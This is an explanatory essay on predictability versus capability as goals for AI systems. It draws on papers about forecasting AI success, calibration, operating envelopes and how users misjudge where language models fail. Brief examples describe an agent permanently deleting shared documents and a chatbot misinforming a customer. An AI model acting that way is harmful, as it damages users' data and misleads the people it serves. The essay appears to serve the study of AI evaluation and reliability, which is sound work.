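# Predictability versus capability as goals in AI system design

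## What do predictability and capability mean for an AI system?

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how much it can do. Developers usually report it as the system's average success rate on a fixed set of test tasks. Predictability is how well a person or program can tell in advance whether the system will succeed on a given task. Most AI research has aimed to raise the average success rate. Some researchers now argue that predictability should be a separate goal, because a person deciding whether to give the system a particular task needs to know how likely it is to succeed on that task, and its average success rate may be a poor guide.

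*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in 2026) illustrates the difference between predictability and capability with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and that of cars C and D on the combination of the two. The failures of cars E and F show no pattern related to either factor.

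Suppose, for simplicity, that car A always arrives on roads below a certain degree of windingness and never on roads above it. A passenger with a map can then sort a thousand journeys into 625 to take and 375 to refuse. The passenger of car F knows that about 375 of the thousand will go wrong, but the road and the weather don't help predict which. A system's operating envelope is the set of cases in which a forecaster can say, with small error, that the system will perform above a required level. Car A has a large operating envelope, while car F may have none for a passenger who wants better odds than 62.5%.

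*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes a similar point using the example of a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict whether they will clear a bar of a given height. Knowing only that they cleared 85% of their attempts is much less useful, because it leaves out how high the bars were.

Predictability is no merit by itself, though. A system that fails every time is perfectly predictable, and so is one that never fails.

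### Outputs and outcomes

Predicting whether a system will succeed is different from predicting what it will do. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes riding to the airport in an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. Likewise, when Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster, Yudkowsky cannot predict the moves but expects Kasparov to win. In both cases he knows the person's goal and believes the person is good enough to reach it from almost any position. The second condition is the weak point when this reasoning is applied to AI systems. If a system's competence has gaps, the forecaster needs to know where they are as well as what the system's goal is.

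The distinction matters most for systems whose users want to be surprised. A text generator, for example, can be both original and dependable. Zhou and colleagues give the case of a language model that writes a marketing speech from an outline. The client needs to foresee whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offending anyone and persuade the audience to buy, but would be disappointed to foresee the wording.

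The outputs of a very simple system can also be easy to predict even when its successes and failures are not. For example, a classifier meant to route customer complaints to one of five departments might send every complaint to the fourth. Anyone can predict its output, but it is right only for the 15% of complaints that belong there. As Zhou and colleagues point out, predicting which complaints those are would require solving the original routing problem. From here on, "predictability" without qualification refers to success and failure, not to the exact output.

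### Who makes the forecast

Predictability is always relative to a predictor, meaning whoever or whatever makes the forecast, with the information and methods it has. Car E's failures look patternless to a passenger who has a map and a weather report, but they might happen only when a low sun shines into its cameras. A passenger who also checked the time of day would then find them easy to predict. The formal measure that Zhou and colleagues propose accounts for this by using the best forecast available within a stated family of predictors.

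They distinguish three kinds of predictor: users, the system itself and a separate model.

Users constantly predict how well an AI system will perform, often without noticing. They may not ask a question because they expect a poor answer, or may discard the answer after reading it. Many base these predictions on how hard the task would be for a person. This works to the extent that the system fails only on tasks people find hard, a property known as difficulty concordance.

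The system can also act as its own predictor, by stating how confident it is or through the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces. This is convenient, but Zhou and colleagues list several drawbacks. The system usually has to run before it can supply the estimate, which costs money. It also has no access to the track record of other systems on similar tasks. Finally, training one system both to perform well and to judge itself well gives it two objectives that may conflict.

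A separate model, often called an assessor, learns from records of a system's past successes and failures and can then forecast whether the system will succeed on a new case before the system runs. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a recent example, a study in *Nature* that draws up an "ability profile" for an AI model and uses it to forecast performance on unfamiliar tasks. This approach requires someone to test the system and keep the result for every case, but most published evaluations give only the total.

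### Ignorance, randomness and the feeling of knowing

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacks information (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome itself is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More observations can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses the example of a die. A person may know everything about how dice work and still have no idea what the next roll will be.

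The distinction between predictability and capability is not sharp, because how predictable a system is depends partly on what the predictor knows. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a die roll is random only in a model that leaves out the microscopic details, and that enough of those details would determine the result. Similarly, a better-informed predictor might foresee AI behavior that a user must treat as chance.

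More data does not always reduce uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden fact has two equally likely values and the available data carries no information about it. After a million observations, both values are still equally likely, yet one observation from the right source would reveal the true one. Similarly, a self-driving car that has only driven in a warm country will not learn about snow from another million journeys there, but it might from a single winter's day elsewhere. When testing an AI system, the variety of test cases can therefore matter more than their number.

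People may also feel that they can predict a system when they cannot. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 participants 20 decisions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The participants then guessed how it would label new sentences and rated how predictable they found it on a seven-point scale. For two groups of 25, the researchers had added random noise to the way the program scores words. These participants guessed less accurately but found the program no less predictable. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between these ratings and the accuracy of the guesses was 0.05, close to zero. Highlighting the important words in colour made the program feel more predictable than showing the same information as a bar chart, but did not affect how accurate the guesses were.

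Higher ratings did go with moderately better guesses when the researchers allowed for curved relationships and for other factors such as trust. In an earlier experiment, with a fictional system that sorts coloured shapes, ratings also differed between more and less predictable versions. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people reading a restaurant review form their own opinion of its mood and mistake this for knowledge of the program. If so, the illusion should be strongest in familiar subjects, which is where most people use AI. That remains a hypothesis. The experiment's noisy groups were also small, and its participants predicted outputs rather than success.

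### Measuring consistency and the quality of forecasts

A system is consistent if it gives the same result each time it runs the same task. For example, two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools) might each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 25 of the 50 runs. One completes the same five tasks every time and always fails the other five, while the other completes each task in two or three of its five runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average cannot separate predictable failure from random failure, and proposes a set of reliability metrics to do so. Consistency helps people predict a system's results but is not enough on its own, because the consistent agent may still fail five tasks that nobody would have picked out beforehand.

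The remaining measures are used to judge the forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. If 62.5% of journeys in car F succeed, a forecaster who gives every journey a 62.5% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between journeys.

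Choosing takes discrimination, which is whether the forecasts rank the successes above the failures. Take five questions, with the forecast made before each answer:

| Question | Forecast of success | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.4 | right | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six possible pairs of a success with a failure. In five of the six, the success had the higher forecast. In the other, question 4 (right) had a lower forecast than question 3 (wrong). This proportion, 5/6 or about 0.83, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of discrimination. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every forecast would make the forecasts badly calibrated but would not change the AUROC, because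 their order would stay the same.

Other self-ratings may be better than stated confidence for ranking a system's answers by their risk of failure. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had language models rate themselves on confidence and several other dimensions, and found that their ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than their confidence did. The best single dimension improved on confidence by roughly eight to ten points of AUROC on average.

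The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The squared gaps in the table add up to 0.86, and dividing by five gives 0.172. Forecasting the overall success rate of 0.6 every time would have scored 0.24. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probability.

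Randomness limits how low a forecaster's expected Brier score can be. The 2023 preprint *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates this limit for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Above that floor, the score depends on the information the predictor uses. Zhou and colleagues report figures from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents attempted navigation tasks. For the same agents and tasks, forecasts based on the overall success rate scored 0.248, and forecasts based on each agent's own success rate lowered this to 0.176. A statistical model given the agent's identity and three features of the task, such as the reward's size and distance, reached 0.154.

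Comparing Brier scores between systems needs care because a low score may reflect a system's high capability, even if the forecaster cannot tell which answers will be wrong. If a system is right 95% of the time, a forecaster who always gives a 0.95 probability that it will be right scores 0.0475 without singling out any failures.

Abstention is declining to answer rather than risking a wrong answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when language models abstain, counts replies such as "I don't know" and replies that point out a flaw in the question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between the share of cases a system answers and its error rate on those cases. In the table, answering every question gives two errors in five. Answering only when the forecast is at least 0.5 leaves three answers, one of them wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, the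 two remaining answers are both right, but the user doesn't get the correct answer to question 4. The deployer, the person or organisation that decides which system to use, for which tasks and with what checks, chooses the threshold.

### How developers train language models

Much of the evidence on predictability concerns language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Scaling such a model means making it larger and training it on more data with more computation. Zhou and colleagues describe the "scaling laws" that let developers forecast a model's average error at this prediction task from its size, data and computation before building it. This kind of predictability is coarse. The forecast is for average error over a large amount of text, so it is of little use to a user with a single question.

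After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add human-feedback training, which adjusts the model towards responses that people or other graders prefer. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare responses, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements come increasingly from refinement after the initial training, which includes human-feedback training.

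## Why make predictability a design goal of its own?

In the abstract of *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues write that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". They make a weaker claim in the introduction, that "all else being equal, more predictable AI systems are preferable".

The weak claim is hard to dispute. If two self-driving cars complete the same share of journeys, a passenger loses nothing by choosing the one whose failures are easier to foresee. The strong claim needs more support because it implies that developers and deployers should sometimes accept a lower success rate to make failures easier to foresee.

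Computer scientists can already prove that a system meets a specification on every input, or measure how often it is right on average. Zhou and colleagues argue that neither is enough for general-purpose AI. Nobody has written a specification of everything users might ask for, so there is none to use in a proof, and users cannot tell from an average which requests will go wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose a third standard, "predictably valid", for a system that may fail often as long as people can tell beforehand where it will succeed. By this standard, a lost parcel counts against a delivery robot if nobody could have predicted the loss, even if an engineer can explain it afterwards.

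An average also depends on which cases the testers include. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. The testers then add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of these, its success rate rises from 50% to 95%, although it is no better at navigating.

### Trust, liability, control and safety

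Zhou and colleagues argue for predictability on the grounds that several things people want from AI, including trust, require it. Passengers trust a self-driving car because they can judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope, not because they understand its software. If they couldn't judge this, they would be likely to rely on the car too much or too little. This is a good reason to want predictability, but not to rank it above performance. The definition of trust that the paper quotes also includes competence and reliability, and people trust lifts without being able to predict their rare breakdowns.

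Liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen and avoided a harm. After a crash on a foggy mountain road, a court might ask whether any diligent method available at the time would have predicted it. That question is easier to answer when a system's failures are predictable. But liability law mostly settles who pays after the harm is done, and the public may be better off with fewer accidents even if blame is harder to assign. A court can also hold a deployer responsible even if no one foresaw the particular error. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

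The argument from control is stronger. Controlling a system means being able to stop it, reject its decisions or correct its behaviour. A driver who is supposed to take over in difficult conditions has to recognise them early enough. Zhou and colleagues argue that a driver who can't may even make things worse. A higher success rate doesn't solve this problem, because many good journeys don't help the driver tell when a bad one is coming. The argument is weaker when someone can check the output before using it. For example, a programmer can test a model's code for bugs without having predicted them.

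Safety is another reason to make predictability a goal. A rule such as "refuse any journey with more than a one in ten thousand risk of injury" works only if someone can estimate the risk of each journey. With good estimates, even an unreliable car can be safe, because it stays in the garage when the risk is high. But refusing can also cause harm. An ambulance service that refused every journey in fog might have a perfect record on the journeys it made, but some patients would never reach hospital.

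Control and safety therefore support the strong claim when errors are very damaging, nobody can catch them afterwards, and little is lost by refusing the task or handing it over. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) restates the claim in a similarly limited form, for high-stakes applications. Trust and liability on their own support little more than the weak claim.

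### Putting the two goals into numbers

To compare the two goals, Zhou and colleagues define each as a quantity. They treat a case as a combination of a task, a system and a user, since the same result can suit one user and not another. In one of their examples, a passenger asks for the shortest route but would rather avoid the winding road because he gets carsick after a heavy dinner. In the simplest version, a case's validity *v* is 1 if the result is good and 0 if it is not.

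Expected validity is the average of *v* over the cases the system will meet. It is the success rate when measured on a representative set of tests.

Unpredictability is the lowest expected Brier score that any forecaster in a given family can reach:

unpredictability = the minimum, over all forecasters *f* in the family, of the average of (*f*(case) − *v*)²

The family has a budget, which might limit its data, computing power or number of features. For instance, a forecaster limited to one feature can predict car A well from how winding the road is, but it predicts car C badly without fogginess as a second feature.

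The operating envelope is the largest set of cases over which expected validity is at least ω and the forecaster's expected error is at most σ. The deployer chooses ω and σ.

Suppose an insurer is choosing between two systems for processing claims. The first handles every typed claim correctly and gets every handwritten one wrong. A fifth of claims are handwritten, so it is right 80% of the time. A forecaster who gives typed claims a success probability of 1 and handwritten ones a probability of 0 never makes an error, so the system's unpredictability is 0. Its envelope is the typed claims, 80% of the total, and it makes no mistakes there.

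The second system is right 95% of the time and fails at random, so the best forecast for every claim is 0.95. The squared gap is 0.05² for the 95% of claims it gets right and 0.95² for the 5% it gets wrong, which averages 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If the insurer requires 99% accuracy, this system has no envelope, because any group of claims a forecaster could pick out would still have a 95% success rate. If the insurer accepts 95%, the envelope covers every claim.

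For any success rate *p*, a forecaster who knows only that rate has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for a system that is right 80% of the time. A better-informed forecaster can improve on this only if the chance of success varies from case to case. In the first system, the chance is 0 for handwritten claims and 1 for typed ones, so knowing the type of claim lowers the expected score from 0.16 to 0. In the second, the chance is the same for every claim, so no information about the claim helps.

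### Why predictability cannot be the only goal

A system that always fails also has an unpredictability of 0, since a forecaster who always predicts failure is never wrong. If "prioritised over performance" meant ranking systems by predictability and using performance only to break ties, a system that never works would beat one that is right 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues don't want this, and in their preprint they give the always-failing system as the reason to look for a Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no available alternative beats on one goal without losing on the other.

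The table compares the insurer's two systems with three others.

| System | Expected validity | Unpredictability | Share of cases in the envelope at a 99% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | none |
| Right 80% of the time, fails at random | 0.80 | 0.16 | none |
| Right 80% of the time, fails only on handwritten claims | 0.80 | 0 | 80% |
| Right 95% of the time, fails at random | 0.95 | 0.0475 | none |
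| Always right | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The weak claim is enough to choose between the two systems that are right 80% of the time. If nobody can build the system that is always right, the frontier consists of the system that fails only on handwritten claims and the system that is right 95% of the time. Neither is better on both goals, so choosing between them also requires a judgement, not contained in the frontier, about how bad errors and refusals are.

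(The envelope figures leave aside a quirk in the definition. Because it restricts only the average within the set, a 99% standard would technically let the insurer add eight handwritten claims to every 800 typed ones, despite knowing that the system will get them wrong.)

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) turns this trade-off into a benchmark for language models. It scores each model together with an assessor, a separate program that forecasts whether the model will succeed. The benchmark rejects the cases with the lowest predicted chance of success first and plots the model's accuracy on the rest. It includes accuracy because a model that always fails would win on forecast quality alone. For the system that fails on handwritten claims, this accuracy-rejection curve starts at 80% and reaches 100% once a fifth of the claims are rejected. For the system with random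 failures, the curve stays at 95% however many claims are rejected.

The deployer then picks an error tolerance and finds the largest share of cases that the system can keep. At a tolerance of 1%, the system that fails on handwritten claims keeps 80% of cases and the other keeps none. At 10%, the first still keeps 80%, but the other keeps all of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two question-answering systems. One is right 66% of the time, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other is right only half the time, but its assessor has a Brier score of 0.029. The less accurate system can keep more questions at strict tolerances.

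For deployers with no particular tolerance in mind, they suggest using the area under the whole curve. On that measure, the system that fails on handwritten claims scores about 0.98 and the more accurate one 0.95. This seems a doubtful way to choose between the systems, because it gives an insurer that rejects nine claims in ten as much weight as one that rejects a handful.

### Simple systems can have obscure errors

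Zhou and colleagues warn that simplifying a system, for example by using a few readable rules instead of a large neural network, makes its behaviour easier to predict but not necessarily its errors. Their example is a classifier that sends every complaint to the fourth department. A forecaster who knows only that it is right 15% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and can improve on this only by learning to sort the complaints. If a more complex classifier sorted everything correctly except complaints in Portuguese, its inner workings would be much harder to understand, but anyone could predict its errors.

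A random system is harder to predict than a simple one. A router that picks a department at random is right for 20% of complaints, and its unpredictability stays at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 even for a forecaster who knows where every complaint belongs. The same forecaster would make no errors in predicting when the constant classifier, which always picks the same department, is right.

Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they measure predictability as the chance that the best predictor is right about whether the system will succeed. They give the random router a score of 0.20, which looks like a mistake, since always predicting failure would be right for 80% of complaints. The corrected score of 0.80 is another reason not to judge systems by predictability alone, because the router scores that high only because it fails so often.

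### Sparklemotion and Juohmaru

The Animal-AI Olympics provides a comparison between two real systems. In this 2019 competition, developers entered agents that had to solve unseen tasks in a simulated arena. Most of the tasks were adapted from research on animal cognition. Burnell and colleagues took the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, which involved reaching a reward in an open space. For each agent, they drew a grid of its success rate at each combination of reward size and distance.

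An agent called Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits were easy to see on the grid. Another agent, Sparklemotion, had results that showed little pattern. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may be the better choice for practical use.

Whether this supports the strong claim depends on how accurate the two agents were, and the accounts differ. Burnell and colleagues describe the agents' success rates as similar, in which case the weak claim is enough to favour Juohmaru. Zhou and colleagues, discussing the same results later, describe Sparklemotion as more accurate but much less predictable, and suggest that a plot of accuracy against predictability could show Juohmaru to be preferable. If Sparklemotion was more accurate, the plot could show only that neither agent beats the other on both goals, and someone would still have to decide how much accuracy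 to give up for predictability.

Sparklemotion may also be less erratic than it looks. Burnell and colleagues found that it did much better when the reward was on one side of it than the other. They had classed left-right position as irrelevant because it shouldn't make a task harder, and the grid of size and distance doesn't show it. A forecaster who knew about this weakness would find Sparklemotion easier to predict. The data is also thin, with 99 tasks spread across the grid and most rewards at middling distances, so some squares contain few results or none.

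### Would enough capability make predictability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability. They respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable system would be reliable anyway, and accept that this is true of a perfect system. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it is well calibrated if it always reports full confidence. They compare it to a classifier that makes no errors and so cannot make more errors for one group of people than for another.

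They consider the objection "practically vacuous" for models that are less than perfect. Current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same identifiable tasks while the other fails on different tasks in every run. Developers can fix the first model's failures or put safeguards around them, but they can't do either for the second. In tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran on 15 models, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, which fits this reply.

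But capability helps more than the reply implies, even before it reaches perfection. Unpredictability can't exceed *p*(1 − *p*) for any forecaster who knows the success rate. This ceiling is 0.09 at 90% accuracy, 0.0099 at 99%, and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so near the top it falls about tenfold with each tenfold cut in errors. The point about harder tests is also weaker than it seems, because an insurer's claims don't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. A system that improves may therefore approach perfection on the task the insurer cares about.

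The ceiling doesn't measure whether anyone can locate the errors that remain. If a system is right 99.9% of the time and fails at random, its Brier score is very low, but a forecaster can't pick out its failures any better than if it failed at random half the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues include a measure that corrects for this, the Winkler score, which gives 1 to a perfect forecaster and 0 to one who always predicts the average success rate. When failures are random, the best possible Winkler score is 0 at any level of accuracy.

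The Brier score also counts every error equally, however much damage it does. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. When the first fails, it puts a file in the wrong folder, while the second has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

Suppose an agent of the second kind has improved to 99.9%. Each success saves a minute of someone's time, and each failure wastes 5,000 minutes, about two working weeks. On average the agent wastes four minutes per task. It would have to be right more than 99.98% of the time to be worth using. If its owner could recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand and do them by hand, the agent would save almost a minute per task at its present accuracy.

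So the objection holds for tasks where errors do little harm and accuracy is already very high, but fails where a single error can outweigh the gains from thousands of successes. It also matters whether someone reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Is consistency always desirable?

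Another objection is that some users don't want a system to behave the same way each time. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every day would not be much use. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and contrast such a tool with a coding agent in an automated build process, where engineers expect the same input to give the same output. Developers can adjust consistency through a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. The same conflict may arise during training, because rewarding consistency could discourage a model from exploring new strategies.

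They reply that the metrics describe a system and that a higher score is not always better. A deployer can give consistency less weight or leave it out.

Much of the objection does not apply to predictability in the sense of foreseeing success. A brainstorming tool can produce different ideas every day and still be certain to produce a few good ones. But sometimes variation in success is itself useful. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems on every attempt, and another always solves the same five and never the rest. If the user can recognise a correct solution and allows ten attempts at each problem, the first agent has a 99.9% chance of solving any given problem, while the second still solves only five. Inconsistency is an advantage here because checking is easy and failed attempts do no harm, and foreseeing failure matters least under those same conditions.

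### The precedent of aviation and nuclear power

Engineers in some older industries have long treated predictable failure as a requirement in its own right. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed these industries' standards to design metrics for AI agents. In aviation, the software standard DO-178C requires flight-critical programs to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Regulators sort failures into four classes, from minor to catastrophic, and require the worst to be the rarest. The target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

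In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers list the ways a plant could fail and estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has modelled thousands of possible reactor failures. Many safety systems also have a safe mode, which they enter when uncertainty passes a set limit and in which they do less but do it dependably. Abstention, where a language model declines to answer, plays a similar role.

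Rabanser and colleagues conclude from these industries that foreseeable failures are preferable to rarer ones that nobody can foresee. In their appendix they soften this to "often preferable", which fits the evidence better. One catastrophe in a billion flight hours is an extremely demanding standard of performance, and no regulator would relax it for an airliner that crashed often but foreseeably. A safe mode gives up some capability for predictability, but only while conditions are uncertain. The precedent is therefore good support for testing predictability separately and setting minimum standards for it, but much weaker support for accepting a system that performs worse overall.

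Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given period under stated conditions. This definition is hard to apply to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody knows the full range of requests, web pages and software tools an agent will encounter, and these change over time. An aircraft manufacturer can state operating limits for speed, altitude and temperature, but there is no agreed list of equivalent quantities for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. Rabanser and colleagues propose to start measuring reliability anyway and develop the formal theory alongside. Software engineers did much the same, counting defects and estimating failure rates before they had mathematical models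 of how reliability grows.

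## Can a more accurate model do worse when people choose its tasks?

A benchmark score is a model's average result on questions the testers chose. In ordinary use, people try a model on a few things, form an opinion of what it is good at, and then give it the tasks they expect it to handle. Its success rate therefore depends on their choices as well as its ability.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, built a formal framework around this difference. Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

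benchmark performance = the sum, over all questions, of *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)

deployed performance = the sum, over all questions, of *h*(*x* | model) × *t*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the benchmark's weight on question *x*, which is the same for every model. The weight *h*(*x* | model) is how often people give the model question *x* after seeing the model work. Replacing one model with another therefore changes both the answers and how often people ask each question.

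Suppose one model correctly answers everything that another does, and more. It will score at least as high on any fixed benchmark, but Vafa and colleagues prove that it can still have a lower success rate in use. The proof needs only one question that the better model gets wrong and one that the weaker model gets right. If a user gives the better model only the first question and the weaker model only the second, the better model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. The proof doesn't show that such reversals are common, since few users would choose so badly.

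Their example of how a reversal might happen is more realistic. Model 1 can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three kinds. Model 1 gets 33% of the 300 questions right, and Model 2 gets 67% right.

A user who tries Model 1 soon sees that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. It gets 100 questions right and none wrong. The same user sees Model 2 solve some hard calculus problems, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and trusts it with all three kinds of question. Model 2 gets 200 right and 100 wrong. In use, Model 1's success rate is 100%, while Model 2's is still 67%.

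Model 2 also gives 100 more correct answers, so the user may not be worse off with it. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an error is worth −*c*, Model 1 is worth 100 and Model 2 is worth 200 − 100*c*. Model 1 is the better choice only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good (*c* > 1). A student who can check each result against an answer key should therefore prefer Model 2, while an engineer who copies results straight into a design should probably prefer Model 1.

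The reversal also depends on the user being mistaken about what the models can do. Someone who knew would lose nothing by switching to Model 2, since they could give it only arithmetic, or add multivariable calculus and get 200 correct answers with no errors. So how often more capable models do worse in practice depends on how people form beliefs about them.

### What people infer from a single answer

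Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people revise their belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. To measure it, they asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's response to a different question and let them revise the estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard collects tasks that were difficult for language models.

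Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each stage trained a program to pick pairs more likely to change someone's mind. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

The program was BERT, a small language model from 2018. It distinguished the pairs that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right and 0.64 for GPT-4 given ten examples. So people generalize in fairly regular ways. One participant explained their reasoning by writing, "This question is just math, it should know". People also react more to mistakes than to successes. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

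People can be wrong when they infer from one correct answer that a model will get another question right. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about how much of their income people spend, which made participants more confident that it would solve an arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which position each player held in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

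People seem to judge other people better than they judge AI systems. In a small follow-up, Vafa and colleagues used questions from high school chemistry and logical deduction, and did not tell participants whether each answer came from a person or an AI system. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person than if it came from an AI system.

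### Eight models compared

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether eight language models were right where people would expect them to be. Each model answered 500 pairs of questions. They used BERT and averages from the survey, rather than new participants, to simulate what a person who had seen one answer would believe about the other.

If the model's second answer was right, it earned *b*, the simulated belief that it would be right. If the answer was wrong, it earned α(1 − *b*), where 1 − *b* is the doubt and α is the harm of an error relative to the value of a correct answer. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. A user who weighs errors this way should give the model a question only if they are at least α/(1 + α) sure that it will succeed, which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

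| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

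(The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scores best at thresholds of 50% and 90% but worst at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca scores best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them too widely and get worse results when errors have serious consequences.

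The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% threshold, only 0.013 separates the best model from the worst, and with 500 pairs and no margins of error, chance could account for much of that. The ranking does run fairly steadily from small models to large ones, which supports the claim. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with cross-entropy as the scoring rule instead, GPT-4 was still the best at a threshold of 95% and came last only at 99%.

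A bigger problem is that, at that threshold, the score measures little more than people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. With α at 99, wrong answers account for nearly all of the highest possible total, about 98% for a model that is right 70% of the time. The scores for both Alpaca and GPT-4 imply that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident in answers that turned out to be wrong.

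The score is an average per error, so it doesn't reflect how many errors a model makes. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, a strong one gets 20 wrong, and users accept 60% of the wrong answers from either. They accept 36 wrong answers from the weak model and 12 from the strong one. The strong model could have a slightly worse score at the 99% threshold and still do much less harm. So the results suggest that people are slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's errors than of Alpaca's, but not that they would be better off with Alpaca.

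The design of the simulation may explain this difference. The simulated person knows whether the model got the first question right but not which model it is. A better model gets the first question right more often, which raises the person's confidence in its next answer, even when that answer is wrong. Something similar may well happen with real people, but they usually see more than one answer before they trust a model with something important. Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that they averaged over people who may generalize differently, and that beliefs may change as people get to know the technology.

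All eight models are also old, dating from around 2023, and current ones would get many of the benchmark questions right. The errors that remain may still be in places people wouldn't expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made up of tasks that people find elementary, reports that several current models from different companies still fail some of them. Someone who has watched such a model solve an advanced problem would have little reason to expect these failures.

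### Learning where a system fails

Experiments with real users give better evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well people do with an AI system. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of error boundary people can learn. They define the error boundary as the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

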